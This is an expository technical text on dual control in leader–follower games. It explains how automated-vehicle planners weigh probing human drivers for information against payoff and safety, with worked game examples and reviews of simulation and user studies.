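Engineers met the same problem when controlling machines whose characteristics they did not know in advance. As Mukha and Kako describe it, the controller aims both to control the object as well as current knowledge allows and to experiment with it so as to control it better later. The Soviet control theorist A. A. Feldbaum called this dual control. His *Dual control theory. I* (1960) compared problems in communication theory with problems in automatic control and posed the design of a statistically optimal dual controller as a mathematical problem. *Dual control theory. II* (1960) derived the optimal algorithm in general form, and *Dual control theory. IV* (1961) extended it to objects with memory and several inputs and outputs.

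A steering command moves a vehicle, and the controller learns something about the vehicle from how it responds. Similarly, the leader's move in a Stackelberg game influences the follower, and the leader learns something about the follower from its response.

*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) gives the modern definition of a dual control effect. A control input has this effect if, with nonzero probability, it can change the controller's uncertainty about a hidden quantity. For a numerical quantity, that means changing the variance or a higher central moment of the belief. For a categorical quantity, it means changing the entropy. At the start of the three-action game with an exact best-responder, A1 and A2 have this effect and A3 doesn't. A move can have a dual control effect and still not be worth playing. In a five-round game, for example, A2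 has the effect, but the leader should still play A3.

### Why the exact solution becomes impossible

The three-action game was easy because the leader could hold only six beliefs. With a noisy follower, every response can lead to a new belief. With three moves and two responses, there are about 60 million possible histories over ten rounds. In a simple repeated game, many of these histories lead to the same belief, because only the number of times each response followed each move matters. On the road, different histories generally lead to different beliefs, because the cars keep moving and the same nudge can mean something different a second later.

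The computation grows very quickly with the number of hidden parameters. Suppose one parameter has ten possible values, and the leader records their probabilities only to the nearest tenth. The leader could then hold 92,378 different beliefs. Two such parameters have 100 combinations of values, which raises the number of possible beliefs to about 43 trillion. The recursion has to find the best move for each belief, in every physical situation and for every number of rounds left.

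When actions are continuous, such as steering angles and accelerations, the leader cannot list all its moves. Hu and Fisac say the main obstacle is that two hard calculations are nested. The planner has to optimise the robot's action, but to evaluate any action it must average over all the human's responses and solve the next optimisation for each one. The belief also becomes harder to store. A normal distribution needs only a mean and a covariance, but the belief is generally no longer normal after one update from observing a noisily rational human.

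*Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes the exact solution for a robot car and a human driver, which would balance probing against payoff optimally. No tractable method exists for computing this solution, so most earlier planners estimated the driver's state passively and acted on the estimate. Sadigh and colleagues don't attempt the exact solution either. They reward the car directly for reducing its uncertainty, but they don't claim that this solves the original problem better.

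Control engineers call this kind of method explicit dual control, because the designer adds a reward for probing. Implicit dual control instead approximates the recursion, so the planner probes only when the predicted later gains outweigh the immediate loss.

### A tree of possible responses

Hu and Fisac's planner is implicit. It builds a tree whose root holds the vehicles' current positions and the robot's current belief about the human. Each branch represents one possible human response and leads to a node with the resulting positions and updated belief. The robot can plan a different action at each node, so its plan can depend on how the human responds. The planner chooses all these actions together to minimise the expected cost over the whole tree, carries out only the first, and then plans again.

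Two approximations make this possible. The planner treats the human's noisy choice as a normal distribution centred on the human's best action, which keeps the belief easy to update. It also replaces the infinite range of possible responses with a few samples. These samples shift with the robot's planned actions and its belief, unlike in many earlier tree-based planners, where they stayed fixed. The planner can therefore predict that nudging left would distinguish two kinds of driver better than staying in the lane.

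The tree would still grow exponentially if it branched at every step, so Hu and Fisac branch it only for the first few. During these dual-control steps, the planner accounts for what it will learn. In the exploitation steps that follow, it extends each branch without splitting it and assumes that observations will provide no more information. One of their illustrations has two dual-control steps followed by four exploitation steps.

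The number of dual-control steps can determine whether the planner finds a cautious probe. In the three-action game, a planner using a tree with only one such step would never choose A2, because in that tree A3 remains best after either response to A2. A tree with two steps would include the option of trying A1 after B2, and the planner would recover the exact solution.

Hu and Fisac compared five planners in a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, running each 100 times. The robot did not know how attentive the human driver was or which lane the driver preferred. The implicit planner scored consistently lower (better) on the driving cost function than an explicit one with a tuned information reward, although both had fewer collisions than the planners that did not probe. In one run, a planner that only adapted passively spent the full ten seconds behind a driver who would have made room, while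 the implicit planner overtook the same driver in six seconds.

These results come from favourable conditions. The simulated humans followed a game-theoretic model computed with the same technique the planner used to predict them, so the robot's model of human behaviour was roughly right from the start. The least cautious designs had collision rates of up to 15 per cent, which is far too high for a road. The implicit planner was also slow, taking 0.48 seconds on average to choose an action that would last 0.2 seconds, and about 4 seconds with three humans nearby.

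### Using the expensive planner sparingly

Later work has tried to keep the benefit of planned learning while reducing computing time. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (Qi, Aori and colleagues, 2025) compared five controllers on a simulated ramp merge, running each 600 times. The other driver was either cautious or aggressive, and the automated car initially assigned equal probability to each. No run ended in a collision.

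| Controller | Merged ahead | Driving cost | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust (plans for the worst case) | 1.0% | 578.8 | 0.05 s |
| Branching, other driver doesn't react | 4.6% | 314.8 | 0.32 s |
| Branching, other driver reacts | 24.6% | 109.7 | 0.43 s |
| Explicit dual | 47.3% | 80.6 | 0.43 s |
| Implicit dual | 43.0% | 68.9 | 1.15 s |

The explicit controller merged ahead slightly more often than the implicit one but used almost twice as much control effort. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to unnecessary probing. That is plausible, but the controllers also weight predicted responses differently. The implicit controller gives more weight to responses that its updated belief makes likely, while the explicit one, as they formulate it, counts every branch equally. Some of the reduction in effort may therefore come from better predictions rather than better-chosen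 probes. The implicit controller differs in the same way from the reactive one, which does not probe, so the fall in cost from 109.7 to 68.9 overstates what active learning alone contributes.

The car seldom needs the implicit dual controller. Qi and colleagues trained a neural network on more than 10,000 simulated situations to pick the simplest controller that would do nearly as well as the best. It chose the implicit dual controller in only 1.4 per cent of steps, the reactive branching controller in 42.3 per cent and the robust one in the rest. The driving cost was 72.3, close to the 68.9 achieved by using the implicit controller at every step, and the average computing time fell from 1.15 to 0.31 seconds. In one merge, the network selected the implicit controller at 0.6 seconds, which accelerated the car briefly. The other car yielded, the belief settled on a cautious driver, and simpler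 controllers finished the manoeuvre. The exact solution of the three-action game similarly confines exploration to the first two rounds.

Even 0.31 seconds is too slow for this controller, which updated every 0.05 seconds in simulation. The hidden parameter had only two possible values, and the tree branched for only two steps.

*When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) describes a method that needs less computation and brings back an explicit reason to probe. The controller predicts how each plan would change the variance of its belief about the other driver and converts the result into a number called clarity, equal to 1/(1 + variance). It then adds a penalty of λ × (1 − clarity), averaged over the planning horizon, to the driving objective it minimizes. As the variance shrinks, clarity approaches 1 and the penalty approaches 0, so the controller needs no separate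 rule for when to stop probing.

The penalty also limits how much extra predicted cost the controller will accept to gain information. Wang and colleagues prove that the predicted cost of the plan it chooses can exceed that of the lowest-cost plan by at most λ × (1 − current clarity), plus any error made by the optimisation software. In their model, the driver's characteristic stays fixed, so the predicted variance can't rise along a plan. Probing can therefore reduce the penalty by at most its current value, and the controller won't accept an increase in predicted cost larger than that reduction. The limit is λ/2 when the variance is 1 and λ/10 when it is 1/9.

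This limits how much a leader gives up to get information, but it is little help in judging how much that information is worth. Under the recursion, the leader would stop probing as soon as the answer could no longer affect its decisions. Under Wang and colleagues' penalty, the leader still has some incentive to probe until the variance is gone, and the designer has to choose λ.

In 500 simulated lane merges per method, their controller succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time, compared with 91.4 per cent for their adaptation of Hu and Fisac's planner. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. Their controller had 6 collisions and the adapted planner had 8, too few to show which collides less often. The new controller took 0.32 seconds per step, compared with 0.82 for the adapted planner, although its merges lasted slightly longer. At an unsignalled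 intersection, the new controller succeeded in 93.2 per cent of runs and the adapted planner in 90.4 per cent.

The controller also widens its safety margins when its estimate of the other driver is uncertain and narrows them as the estimate improves, so it is hard to credit the improvement to probing alone. In separate simulations, Wang and colleagues removed the adaptive margins but kept the incentive to probe, and the success rate fell from 92.9 to 88.2 per cent. That drop is larger than the difference between their full controller and Hu and Fisac's planner in either traffic scenario.

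## Can a leader be rewarded simply for reducing uncertainty?

Explicit dual control rewards the leader for becoming more certain about the follower, and an ordinary planner weighs that reward against the leader's other goals. The 2016 planner by Sadigh and colleagues works this way, and researchers still use it as a benchmark for newer driving planners.

The reward is the information gain, which is the expected fall in the entropy of the leader's belief. For a move A and a belief b, it is

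H(b) − Σ P(B | A, b) × H(b′),

where H is entropy and b′ is again the belief after response B. A surprising response can leave the leader less certain than before, but on average the entropy never rises.

Under this formula, the leader gets no reward for randomness alone. A follower who tossed a coin would be hard to predict, but its responses would leave the leader's belief unchanged, so the information gain would be zero. Milder noise reduces the reward without eliminating it. For the earlier follower, whose α is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6, learning α would lower the entropy by ln 2, or 0.69 nats. One play of A2 is expected to lower it by 0.46 nats if the follower's precision η is 5, but by only 0.04 nats if η is 1.

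### How the planner chooses a probe

The planner starts with a probability for each of a few driver types. Sadigh and colleagues tested it with two types, attentive and distracted, and the planner treated each driver's type as fixed throughout the encounter.

Each type has its own reward function, which serves as the follower's payoff. Sadigh and colleagues recorded people driving in a simulator among automated cars that followed fixed routes. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to look for a reward function that would make the recorded behaviour close to optimal. The result was a weighted sum of features such as speed, lane position and closeness to other cars, and it described a generic driver. They created the two types by adjusting the weights on collision avoidance by hand. The planner therefore models a distracted driver as someone who cares less about crashing, which is only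 a rough approximation of someone looking at a phone.

The planner predicts how each type of driver would respond to any sequence of steering and acceleration commands it might carry out. It assumes the other driver knows the whole sequence in advance and chooses the best reply. Real drivers see only what the car has done so far, so the assumption is safer over a short horizon than a long one. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later account of this research, describes the model as a two-player leader–follower game.

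The planner then uses Bayes' rule and the quantal response formula to predict how each response would change its belief. The reductions in entropy at each step add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy. Since the starting entropy is fixed, the planner only has to find the commands that minimize the expected entropy at the end of the horizon.

Since the planner can't try every possible command, it improves a candidate plan by following the gradient, which shows how the score would change if each command changed slightly. Write x for the leader's commands, y for the follower's, G(x, y) for the leader's score and U(x, y, θ) for the follower's payoff. A change in x affects the score directly and also through the follower's best response y\*:

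dG/dx = ∂G/∂x + (∂G/∂y) × (dy\*/dx).

The last factor looks as if it would require solving the follower's problem again for every small change in x. Sadigh and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that ∂U/∂y is zero at a best response. Because it must still be zero after x changes, differentiating gives

dy\*/dx = −(∂²U/∂y²)⁻¹ × ∂²U/∂y∂x.

The planner does this for each driver type and averages the results using its current belief.

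As a small example, let x be how far the leader nudges towards the follower's lane and y how hard the follower brakes, and let the follower's payoff be θxy − y²/2. The best response is y\* = θx, so dy\*/dx = θ, as the formula gives. Suppose θ is 0.9 for an attentive driver and 0.1 for a distracted one, and the leader thinks the two equally likely. With η = 1, the follower's braking varies around its best response with a standard deviation of 1. If the leader evaluates each type at its best response, as Sadigh and colleagues' planner does, a nudge of 1 lowers the entropy of the leader's belief by only 0.01 nats, because the two types react too similarly. A nudge of 2.5 lowers it by 0.33 nats, and a nudge of 5 by 0.69, which removes almost all of the uncertainty.

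The gradient is zero when x is 0, because a tiny nudge barely separates the two types. A gradient search starting from a plan with no nudge would therefore stay there, even though larger nudges would be much more informative.

The car replans at every time step. Once the other driver has shown which type they are, little entropy remains, so a new plan gains little from including a probe.

In the braking example, information gain on its own always favours a bigger nudge. Sadigh and colleagues therefore combine it with the car's ordinary objective. The reward at each step is

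fall in entropy + w × task reward,

where the task reward covers goals such as avoiding collisions. They chose the weight w by experiment. Their paper calls it λ, but here λ is the weight on information, so the leader maximises payoff + λ × information gain. The two versions rank plans in the same way when λ = 1/w. Raising the weight in their formula makes the car probe less, while raising λ makes it probe more.

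### How much payoff is a nat worth?

In the three-action game with a uniform belief, A2 splits the range of α at 1/3 and has an information gain of 0.64 nats. A1 splits it at 7/15 and yields 0.69 nats. A yes-or-no answer is most informative when both answers are equally likely, and 7/15 is close to one half. A3 yields nothing. Adding λ times these amounts to the expected payoffs gives the leader's scores:

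| λ | A1 | A2 | A3 | Leader plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.73 | 0.33 | 2.00 | A3 |
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.97 | 2.00 | A3 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 2.24 | 2.00 | A2 |
| 20 | 13.09 | 13.06 | 2.00 | A1 |

Geary and colleagues calculated the scores for λ = 1 and found that the leader still preferred the safe move. A2's expected payoff is 5/3 lower than A3's, so the leader prefers A2 to A3 only if λ is above (5/3)/0.64, or about 2.62. If λ is above about 19.6, A1's small advantage in nats outweighs its lower payoff, and the leader starts with A1, the riskiest move in the game.

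Multiplying every payoff in the table by ten changes only the unit of payoff, so an exact best-responder and a leader who plans optimally behave as before. But the leader with an information bonus now needs a λ of 26.2 before it will play A2. The threshold also depends on the unit of information. Measured in bits instead of nats, the gain from A2 is 0.92, and the original threshold falls to about 1.8.

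λ is therefore an exchange rate between information and payoff, and a value that works in one game may fail in another. Geary and colleagues also kept λ at 1 in their simulated lane merge, where merging behind earned a certain 1. There the leader also had an exploratory move, such as nudging, that earned 2 if the other driver gave way and −1 if not. With a uniform belief, this move had an expected payoff of 0.5 and an information gain of 0.69 nats, so its score was 1.19 and the leader explored. The threshold in that game was about 0.72. A λ of 1 was enough to start exploration in the merge but less than half of what the three-action game required.

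With any λ between about 2.62 and 19.6, the bonus produces the optimal plan for games of six or more rounds, even though the leader looks only one response ahead. Suppose λ is 3 and the leader plays A2 first. If it sees B1, no pure action can give it more information, and it plays A3 from then on. If it sees B2, A1 has an expected payoff of 1.4 and an information gain of 0.50 nats, for a score of 2.9, so the leader tries A1. The response determines whether it should continue with A1 or switch to A3.

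However, the bonus does not depend on how many rounds remain. A leader with λ = 3 would also play A2 in a one-round game, giving up 5/3 in expected payoff for information it could never use. In a five-round game it would earn 9.53 on average instead of 10. A leader with λ = 1 makes the opposite mistake and plays A3 throughout a 20-round game, earning 40 instead of an expected 47.53. No fixed λ is right for both short and long games. A designer could lower λ as the end approaches, but would need to know roughly what the information was worth to choose the schedule.

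The bonus also rewards information that can't change the leader's decision. With λ = 20, for example, a leader who has tried A1 and seen B2 then plays A2, although it should play A3 whatever A2 would reveal. Geary and colleagues address this flaw with a property they call information sufficiency.

### What the driving tests measured

Sadigh and colleagues tested their planner in three simulated scenarios:

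- On a highway, the automated car could nudge into the lane of the car beside it.
- In a single lane, it could brake in front of the car behind it.
- At an intersection, it could inch forward to see if the other driver would stop.

In each scenario, the experiments compared an active car, which used the combined reward, with a passive car, which only tried to avoid collisions and updated its belief from whatever it happened to observe.

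The simulated drivers followed the same reward functions that the planner used to predict them. The active car had the more accurate belief about them in every scenario, and the passive car sometimes mistook attentive drivers for distracted ones or the reverse. But the comparison favours probing, because the passive car's reward gave it no incentive to do anything except stay in its lane on the highway and wait at the intersection. A passive car rewarded for crossing the intersection might have learned something about the driver just by trying to cross.

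Eight people then drove the same scenarios in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. All were aged 21 to 26 and had a licence and at least two years' driving experience. Everyone drove against both the active and the passive car, once while attentive and once while distracted, in an order that varied between participants. They were told to watch the road and avoid collisions when attentive, and they played a game on a mobile phone when distracted. Sadigh and colleagues recorded the car's estimate of the probability that the driver was attentive throughout each drive.

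Across both kinds of car, this probability averaged 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. The active car separated the two groups better than the passive car. An analysis of variance found a strong interaction between the type of car and the driver's state (F = 1,444.8), and all four combinations differed from one another at p < 0.0001. With only eight participants, statistics this extreme probably come from counting many readings within each drive, and readings taken moments apart are far from independent. The direction of the result, which was the same in all three scenarios, is more convincing than its precision.

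Probing helped because attentive and distracted drivers responded to it differently. Attentive drivers kept further away when the automated car nudged or braked in front of them, and at the intersection they tended to slow down and not cross. Distracted drivers reacted much less. When the automated car didn't probe, the two groups drove similarly.

These results concern how accurately the car judged the driver. The 2016 study did not test whether better judgement led to a higher overall payoff, such as quicker merges at the same level of safety. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the driver's state is not the end goal.

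The journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), finds that a car drives more efficiently when it predicts people's reactions with a model learned in advance than when it treats other vehicles as moving obstacles. The car can also aim for a particular reaction, such as getting the other driver to change lanes or go first at an intersection. The paper reports that adding probing improves efficiency and outperforms passive estimation. Some of the signals look deliberate, such as reversing at an intersection to make the other driver go first, but they come from the optimisation rather than a hand-written rule. These results are distinct, because a car can gain from influencing another driver without learning anything about them.

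A more recent comparison suggests that the amount of information a planner gains is a poor guide to its driving performance. Wang and colleagues reimplemented the 2018 method as one of the baselines in their lane-merge tests. It gained an average of 0.188 nats of information per run and succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time. Another baseline, which combined Bayesian learning with a planner that samples many possible trajectories, gained 0.190 nats and succeeded 92.6 per cent of the time. A third baseline managed risk but did not try to learn about the driver. It gained only 0.078 nats, yet it succeeded 85.6 per cent of the time, almost as often as the 2018 method. The planners differ in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of probing.

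### Do human drivers seek information?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pride and Prejudice*, used information gain to model how people change lanes, and fitted their model to recordings of traffic on US highways. Each driver in the model had weights on "inquiry" (the expected information from the other car's reaction), on communicating the driver's own intentions, and on ordinary goals such as speed and comfort.

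In held-out scenes of mandatory lane changes, a model without communication mispredicted the car's final position by 1.72 metres on average. The full model reduced the error to 1.46 metres. Removing only the inquiry reward raised it to 1.57 metres, so information gain accounted for a little under half of the improvement. Removing the reward for expressing intentions had about the same effect.

The fitted weights on inquiry averaged close to zero but varied widely between drivers. If the model is right, some people make moves that prompt informative reactions and others avoid them. This fits the idea that probing is a normal part of driving, but it gives little support for designing a planner on the assumption that every driver is used to it.

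Li and colleagues also tried rewarding the largest difference between the predicted reactions of different driver types, regardless of how likely those types were. This version predicted lane changes almost as well as the original, but in one case it led the simulated car into a collision. They suggest that it encouraged more aggressive probing because it ignored how unlikely the extreme cases were. Information gain weights each type by the probability the leader assigns to it, so an improbable type adds little to the reward.

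### The risk to the person being probed

A probe can endanger someone who never agreed to be tested. The problem is worst when the leader wants to know whether another driver is paying attention. Braking in front of a driver is a good test of attention because a distracted driver reacts late, but that late reaction also makes the test most dangerous when the driver is distracted.

Sadigh and colleagues keep collision avoidance in the task reward so that the car still protects itself and others while it probes. Their user study provides some evidence that this works. The active car moved back into its own lane when the driver beside it was distracted, and it braked less in front of distracted drivers. At the intersection, it stopped and sometimes backed up. But the car could adjust only after it had begun probing and the driver had failed to react.

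A large enough information bonus can outweigh a penalty for collisions. In the three-action game, a leader with λ = 20 starts with A1 despite a 7/15 chance of the outcome in which it loses 5. If that loss rises to 13 while the follower's switching point stays the same, the leader no longer starts with A1 unless λ is above about 88.

As in the planner by Wang and colleagues, the remaining uncertainty limits the bonus for probing. With two equally likely driver types, the bonus is at most 0.69λ. If the penalty for a crash is C and a safe plan is just as good in every other respect, the leader will accept a predicted crash probability of at most 0.69λ/C. With λ = 1 and C = 1,000, this limit is about 1 in 1,400. That would be far too high for a manoeuvre that a car might make many times a day, so C would have to be much larger.

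Even this limit applies only to crashes that the planner can predict. Sadigh and colleagues' planner considers one exact response from each driver type, so it doesn't account for a driver who fits neither type or who makes an unusual mistake. Sadigh and colleagues recognise that their driver models may be inaccurate and describe safe exploration as crucial future work.

### Limits on how far a probe can go

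A constraint can be stricter than a penalty because it rules out plans whose predicted risk is too high, no matter how informative they are. Wang and colleagues base their constraint on conditional value at risk, which here means the average safety margin in the worst 5 per cent of predicted cases. This average must stay above a fixed minimum plus an amount proportional to the variance of the car's belief about the other driver.

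The planner can still break the constraint by falling short of the required margin, but it incurs a penalty for each shortfall. Without this allowance, it could reach a situation where no plan satisfied the constraint, leaving it with nothing to carry out. The penalty is again finite, but it now applies to a margin that the car should normally maintain well before a collision.

In simulations of the lane merge and an intersection, Wang and colleagues' planner had 13 collisions in 1,000 runs, compared with 31 for their version of the 2018 method. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the team had to adapt the older method to their own benchmark, and the planners differ in more than their safety rules.

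Their tests of simplified versions give a better idea of how much risk probing adds. A version with fixed safety margins and no incentive to probe collided in 0.5 per cent of runs. A version that probed without adjusting its margins collided in 2.1 per cent, and the full planner in 0.9 per cent, so the adjustable margins removed much but not all of the extra risk. The full planner also succeeded more often than the version with fixed margins (92.9 against 86.7 per cent) and took 5.6 seconds on average instead of 7.9. Whether this is a good trade depends on how one weighs extra collisions against quicker journeys, and people in the other cars might weigh them differently.

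*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) also limits the conditional value at risk of probes. In its merging example, the automated car's probe first leads it to think the other driver is more likely to be aggressive. The driver then adjusts their speed, and the car's belief shifts towards neutral before settling on cooperative. The car would have misjudged the driver if it had acted on its first impression. Gathering more evidence corrects such errors, but it also prolongs the test for the other driver.

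### How people react to these cars

Sadigh and colleagues did not ask participants whether they minded being probed. They note that people may not always react well to it and suggest that it could make a defensive driver more aggressive.

Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, tested a controller from this line of research on 20 drivers. They changed its model of how the car moves and retuned its reward weights to suit their simulator. The drivers took part in pairs, wearing virtual-reality headsets. Each drove 40 merges, half against the other participant and half against an automated car, but the researchers told them they would only meet each other. The drivers pressed buttons on the steering wheel to report how safe they felt.

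At the end of a merge, participants felt safe less often when the other car was automated. They also spent significantly more time looking at it, which Scarì and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater mental effort. About 3 per cent of merges with the automated car ended in a collision, compared with about 1 per cent of merges between two people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

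The study compared the controller with human drivers, not with the same controller without a reward for information. It therefore can't show whether the discomfort came from probing or from some other feature of the car's driving, such as abrupt changes of speed. Li and colleagues also gave questionnaires to ten people in a driving simulator, but people drove both cars, and the questions covered trust, road rage and how clearly each driver had communicated. To measure acceptance of probing directly, an experiment would have to switch the information reward on and off while keeping the rest of the controller the same.

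In Scarì and colleagues' study, the automated cars had their own colours, but nobody told the participants what the colours meant. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, and several described the automated ones as aggressive or hard to predict. One wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do". Some of the thirteen sped up to get ahead of these cars, while others kept their distance or let them go first. A planner that assumed fixed driver types could classify the first group as aggressive and the second as considerate, even though both were partly reacting to its driving.

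## How can a leader tell useful information from useless information?

An information bonus can reward probing even after the leader knows which move to play. To prevent this, Geary and colleagues (2022) ask for information sufficiency, which means that the bonus should fade once further information no longer helps the leader. They argue that exploration should depend on how much the unknown facts could affect the leader's payoff, and the amount of remaining uncertainty is a poor guide to that.

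### The two-action game

In their example game, the leader and the follower have two actions each. As before, each cell gives the leader's reward and then the follower's.

| Follower's response | Leader plays A1 | Leader plays A2 |
|---|---|---|
| B1 | (5, −4) | (1, −4) |
| B2 | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) |

Choosing B1 lowers the follower's own payoff by 5 whichever move the leader makes, but raises the leader's payoff by 7 after A1 and by only 1 after A2. The follower therefore switches to B1 at α = 5/12 after A1 and at α = 5/6 after A2. A leader who knew α would play A1 above 5/12 and A2 below it.

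With a uniform belief, A1 has an expected payoff of 25/12 (about 2.08) and A2 of 1/6. A leader who considers only immediate payoff therefore plays A1 and learns from the response, without needing an extra incentive to explore. If the follower answers B1, the leader knows that α is above 5/12 and that A1 will earn 5 in every round, the highest payoff in the table. Playing A2 would still show whether α is above 5/6, but this information is useless because the leader would go back to A1 either way.

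### Expected reward gain

Geary and colleagues propose a bonus based on the leader's predicted payoffs. Let F(b) be the sum of the expected payoffs of all the leader's actions under belief b:

F(b) = Σ r(A, b).

The expected reward gain from a move A is the average size of the change in F once the leader has seen the response:

Σ P(B | A, b) × |F(b′) − F(b)|,

where this second sum runs over the follower's responses. The leader multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the move's expected payoff.

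Under the uniform belief, F is 25/12 + 1/6 = 2.25. If the leader plays A1, the follower answers B1 with probability 7/12. The predicted payoffs of A1 and A2 then become 5 and 2/7, so F rises by 3.04 to 5.29. With probability 5/12 the follower answers B2, the predicted payoffs become −2 and 0, and F falls by 4.25. The expected reward gain of A1 is the average size of these changes, 7/12 × 3.04 + 5/12 × 4.25 = 3.54.

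The information gain from the same move depends only on the probabilities of the two answers and equals −(7/12) ln(7/12) − (5/12) ln(5/12) = 0.68 nats. The value of information depends on the best action after each answer. The leader can earn 5 after B1, and 0 after B2 if it switches to A2. Its expected payoff is 2.92, compared with 2.08 without the answer, so the value of the information is 0.83.

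| Belief about α | Move | Information gain (nats) | Expected reward gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | A1 | 0.68 | 3.54 | 0.83 |
| Uniform on [0, 1] | A2 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Uniform on [5/12, 1] | A1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform on [5/12, 1] | A2 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0 |

Once the leader knows that α is above 5/12, the information gain from A2 rises because the leader is now less sure how the follower would respond. The expected reward gain falls by two thirds, and the value of information stays at zero.

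### Why the bonus does not reach zero

The remaining 0.41 comes entirely from an action that the leader does not intend to repeat. F is 5.29 before the leader plays A2. It rises to 6 if the follower responds with B1, which has probability 2/7, and falls to 5 otherwise. The predicted payoff of A1 stays at 5, and only the prediction for A2 changes.

"Gain" is also a misleading word for what the formula measures. An expected payoff is an average over the leader's belief, so F is linear in that belief. The leader's possible updated beliefs average to its current one, so the possible new values of F average to the current value of F, and the expected change is zero for every move. In the calculation for A1, the rise and the fall each contribute 1.77 to the bonus, but they would cancel without the absolute value. The bonus therefore measures how far the leader's predictions are likely to move in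 either direction, not how much its decisions are likely to improve. The value of information depends on the highest expected payoff rather than the sum.

With λ = 1, the leftover bonus does no harm in this game because A2 scores only 0.69, while A1 scores 5. With information gain as the bonus, A2 would still score only 0.88. A leader rewarded for information gain would make the useless probe once λ passed 7.9, while a leader rewarded for expected reward gain would make it once λ passed 11.55. Expected reward gain therefore makes that mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

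The sum also depends on how the designer lists the leader's actions. For example, A2 might appear twice, as a nudge with the indicator on and a nudge with it off. If followers respond to both in the same way, the leftover bonus doubles to 0.82, even though the leader's problem is unchanged.

### What payoff units buy

Expected reward gain has the same units as payoff, so it avoids the scaling problem of information gain. If a designer multiplies every payoff by ten, the bonus also grows tenfold, and the leader makes the same choices with the same λ.

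The bonus is also easy to compute, because the leader needs only the expected payoff of each action after each possible response and doesn't have to plan later rounds. However, the one-step value of information uses the same expected payoffs, with a maximum in place of the sum.

In the three-action game, the sum helps. With λ = 1 and a uniform belief, A2 scores 4.07, A1 3.96 and A3 2, so the leader starts with A2, the cautious probe. If it sees B2, it tries A1, which then scores 3.96. If it sees B1, it settles on A3. This is the exact plan for games of six or more rounds, which the one-step value of information does not find. Expected reward gain includes A2's effect on the prediction about A1, even though A1 isn't yet the best action. It counts changes in predictions regardless of which action is currently best, which is also why it produced the useless 0.41 in the two-action game.

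The leader plays A2 first only if λ is between about 0.45 and 1.11, and above that it starts with the riskier A1. With information gain, the corresponding range was proportionally much wider, from 2.62 to 19.6. Because the units are common, a λ that works in one game still works after that game is rescaled, but λ = 1 may not work in another game. Like information gain, the bonus doesn't depend on how many rounds remain.

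### Large penalties and cancelling predictions

Because the bonus grows with the payoffs, it also grows with the loss from failure. In the earlier version of the three-action game, the leader loses 13 instead of 5 if A1 fails, while the follower's switching point is still 7/15. The larger loss lowers A1's expected payoff by 3.73 but raises its bonus by 3.98, so the leader rates A1 more highly than when the loss is 5. With λ = 1, a larger loss from failure raises the leader's rating of any action it thinks is more likely to succeed than to fail.

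If the cell is instead (−1005, 882), the switching point is still 7/15, but failure is more like a crash. The leader plays A2, sees B2, and believes that A1 will fail with probability 1/5. The expected payoff of A1 is about −199, but its bonus is about 323, so the leader tries it. The most it can gain over the safe move is 1 per round. An optimal planner would take that risk only with at least 252 rounds left, and a leader rewarded for information gain would take it only if λ were above about 400. In driving, expected reward gain therefore needs a separate safety constraint, because a severe collision penalty can make it more attractive to test whether a collision will happen.

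The bonus can also be zero when the information is valuable. This happens in the game with followers P and Q if the leader has a safe third action that always earns 0.6. The leader earns 1 if the follower plays Left. As exact best-responders, P plays Left only against Top and Q only against Bottom. If P and Q are equally likely, Top and Bottom each have an expected payoff of 0.5, so the leader prefers the safe action. One trial of Top would identify the follower and let the leader earn 1 a round from then on, 0.4 more than the safe action. But the response raises the predicted payoff of either Top or Bottom by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5, so F stays at 1.6. The expected reward gain is therefore zero, and no λ will make the leader explore. If the bonus were information gain instead, a λ of 0.15 would be enough. Adding up the absolute changes for each action would prevent this cancellation,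 but large penalties would still inflate the bonus.

### Three cars in a lane merge

Geary and colleagues tested the idea in the simulated lane merge where a leader without a bonus always merged behind. The full payoff table is:

| Leader's action | Other driver gives way | Other driver stays ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead | (3, −2) | (−10, 3) |
| Merge behind | (0, −2) | (1, 3) |
| Nudge | (2, 0) | (−1, 3) |

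The other driver gives way to a merge ahead if α is above 5/18 and to a nudge if α is above 1/2. The nudge stands for any move that tests the driver without committing the car, such as edging towards the lane or switching on the indicator.

The planner by Sadigh and colleagues adds its bonus when choosing steering and acceleration. Here the leader adds the bonus one level higher, when choosing among the three actions, where the payoffs are fixed numbers it can sum. A separate planner then turns the chosen action into a path, planning 1.2 seconds ahead.

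The simulations used λ = 1 for both bonuses and two values of the other driver's altruism.

| Leader's reward | α = 0.2 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff only | Merges behind at once | Merges behind at once |
| Payoff plus information gain | Nudges, then merges behind | Nudges, sees the other car give way, then merges behind anyway |
| Payoff plus expected reward gain | Nudges, tries to merge ahead, goes back to nudging, then merges behind | Nudges for longer, then merges ahead |

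At α = 0.9, merging ahead was the best outcome, and only the car using expected reward gain achieved it. The car using information gain started with a score of 1.19 for nudging and 1 for merging behind. Geary and colleagues say it retreated because this margin was small and nudging's bonus then shrank by more than its expected payoff grew.

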